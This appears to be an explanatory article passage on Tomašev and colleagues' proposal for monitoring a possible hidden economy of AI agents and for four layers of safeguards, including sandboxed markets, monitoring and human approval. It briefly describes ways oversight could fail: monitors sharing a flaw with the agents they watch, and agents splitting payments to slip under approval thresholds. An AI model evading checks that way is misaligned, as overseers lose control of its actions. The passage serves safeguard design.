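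National statistics could show productivity falling while a dense network of agents is forming. Tomašev and colleagues note that firms adopting a new technology first spend heavily on reorganisation, which can lower measured productivity before it rises.

They suggest monitoring three things: the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities, and whether stable clusters form that exchange a lot of information. The last is the closest to a test for a hidden machine economy, but ordinary business would also produce such clusters, for example when a retailer's agents query the same supplier's agents all day. All three require records of which agents worked together, and none of the public data sources contains these. The hypothesis remains theoretical.

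The proposed safeguards have four layers: market design, the safety of each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The markets would be separate from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through approved channels, and a person would check outputs such as payments or code before they affected anything outside.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that several layers help only if they fail for different reasons. If each of the four layers misses a tenth of harmful events and the misses are independent, all four fail together once in 10,000 events. If a common flaw defeats all four in 1 per cent of events, they fail together about a hundred times as often. The layers could share such a flaw if, for example, the monitoring agents run on the same model as the agents they monitor.

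The human checks would be the hardest part to keep up. Breeden thinks it's unrealistic to have a person approve everything agents do, and waiting for approval would remove the speed that makes agents useful. Checking only payments above a certain size would be faster, but agents could split a large payment into small ones.

The operator's log would be better evidence than any existing source, but only about the agents inside the market. Most of the agents that matter to financial supervisors already trade elsewhere. Their owners would need a reason to move them, such as access to payment systems open only to agents with an audited history.
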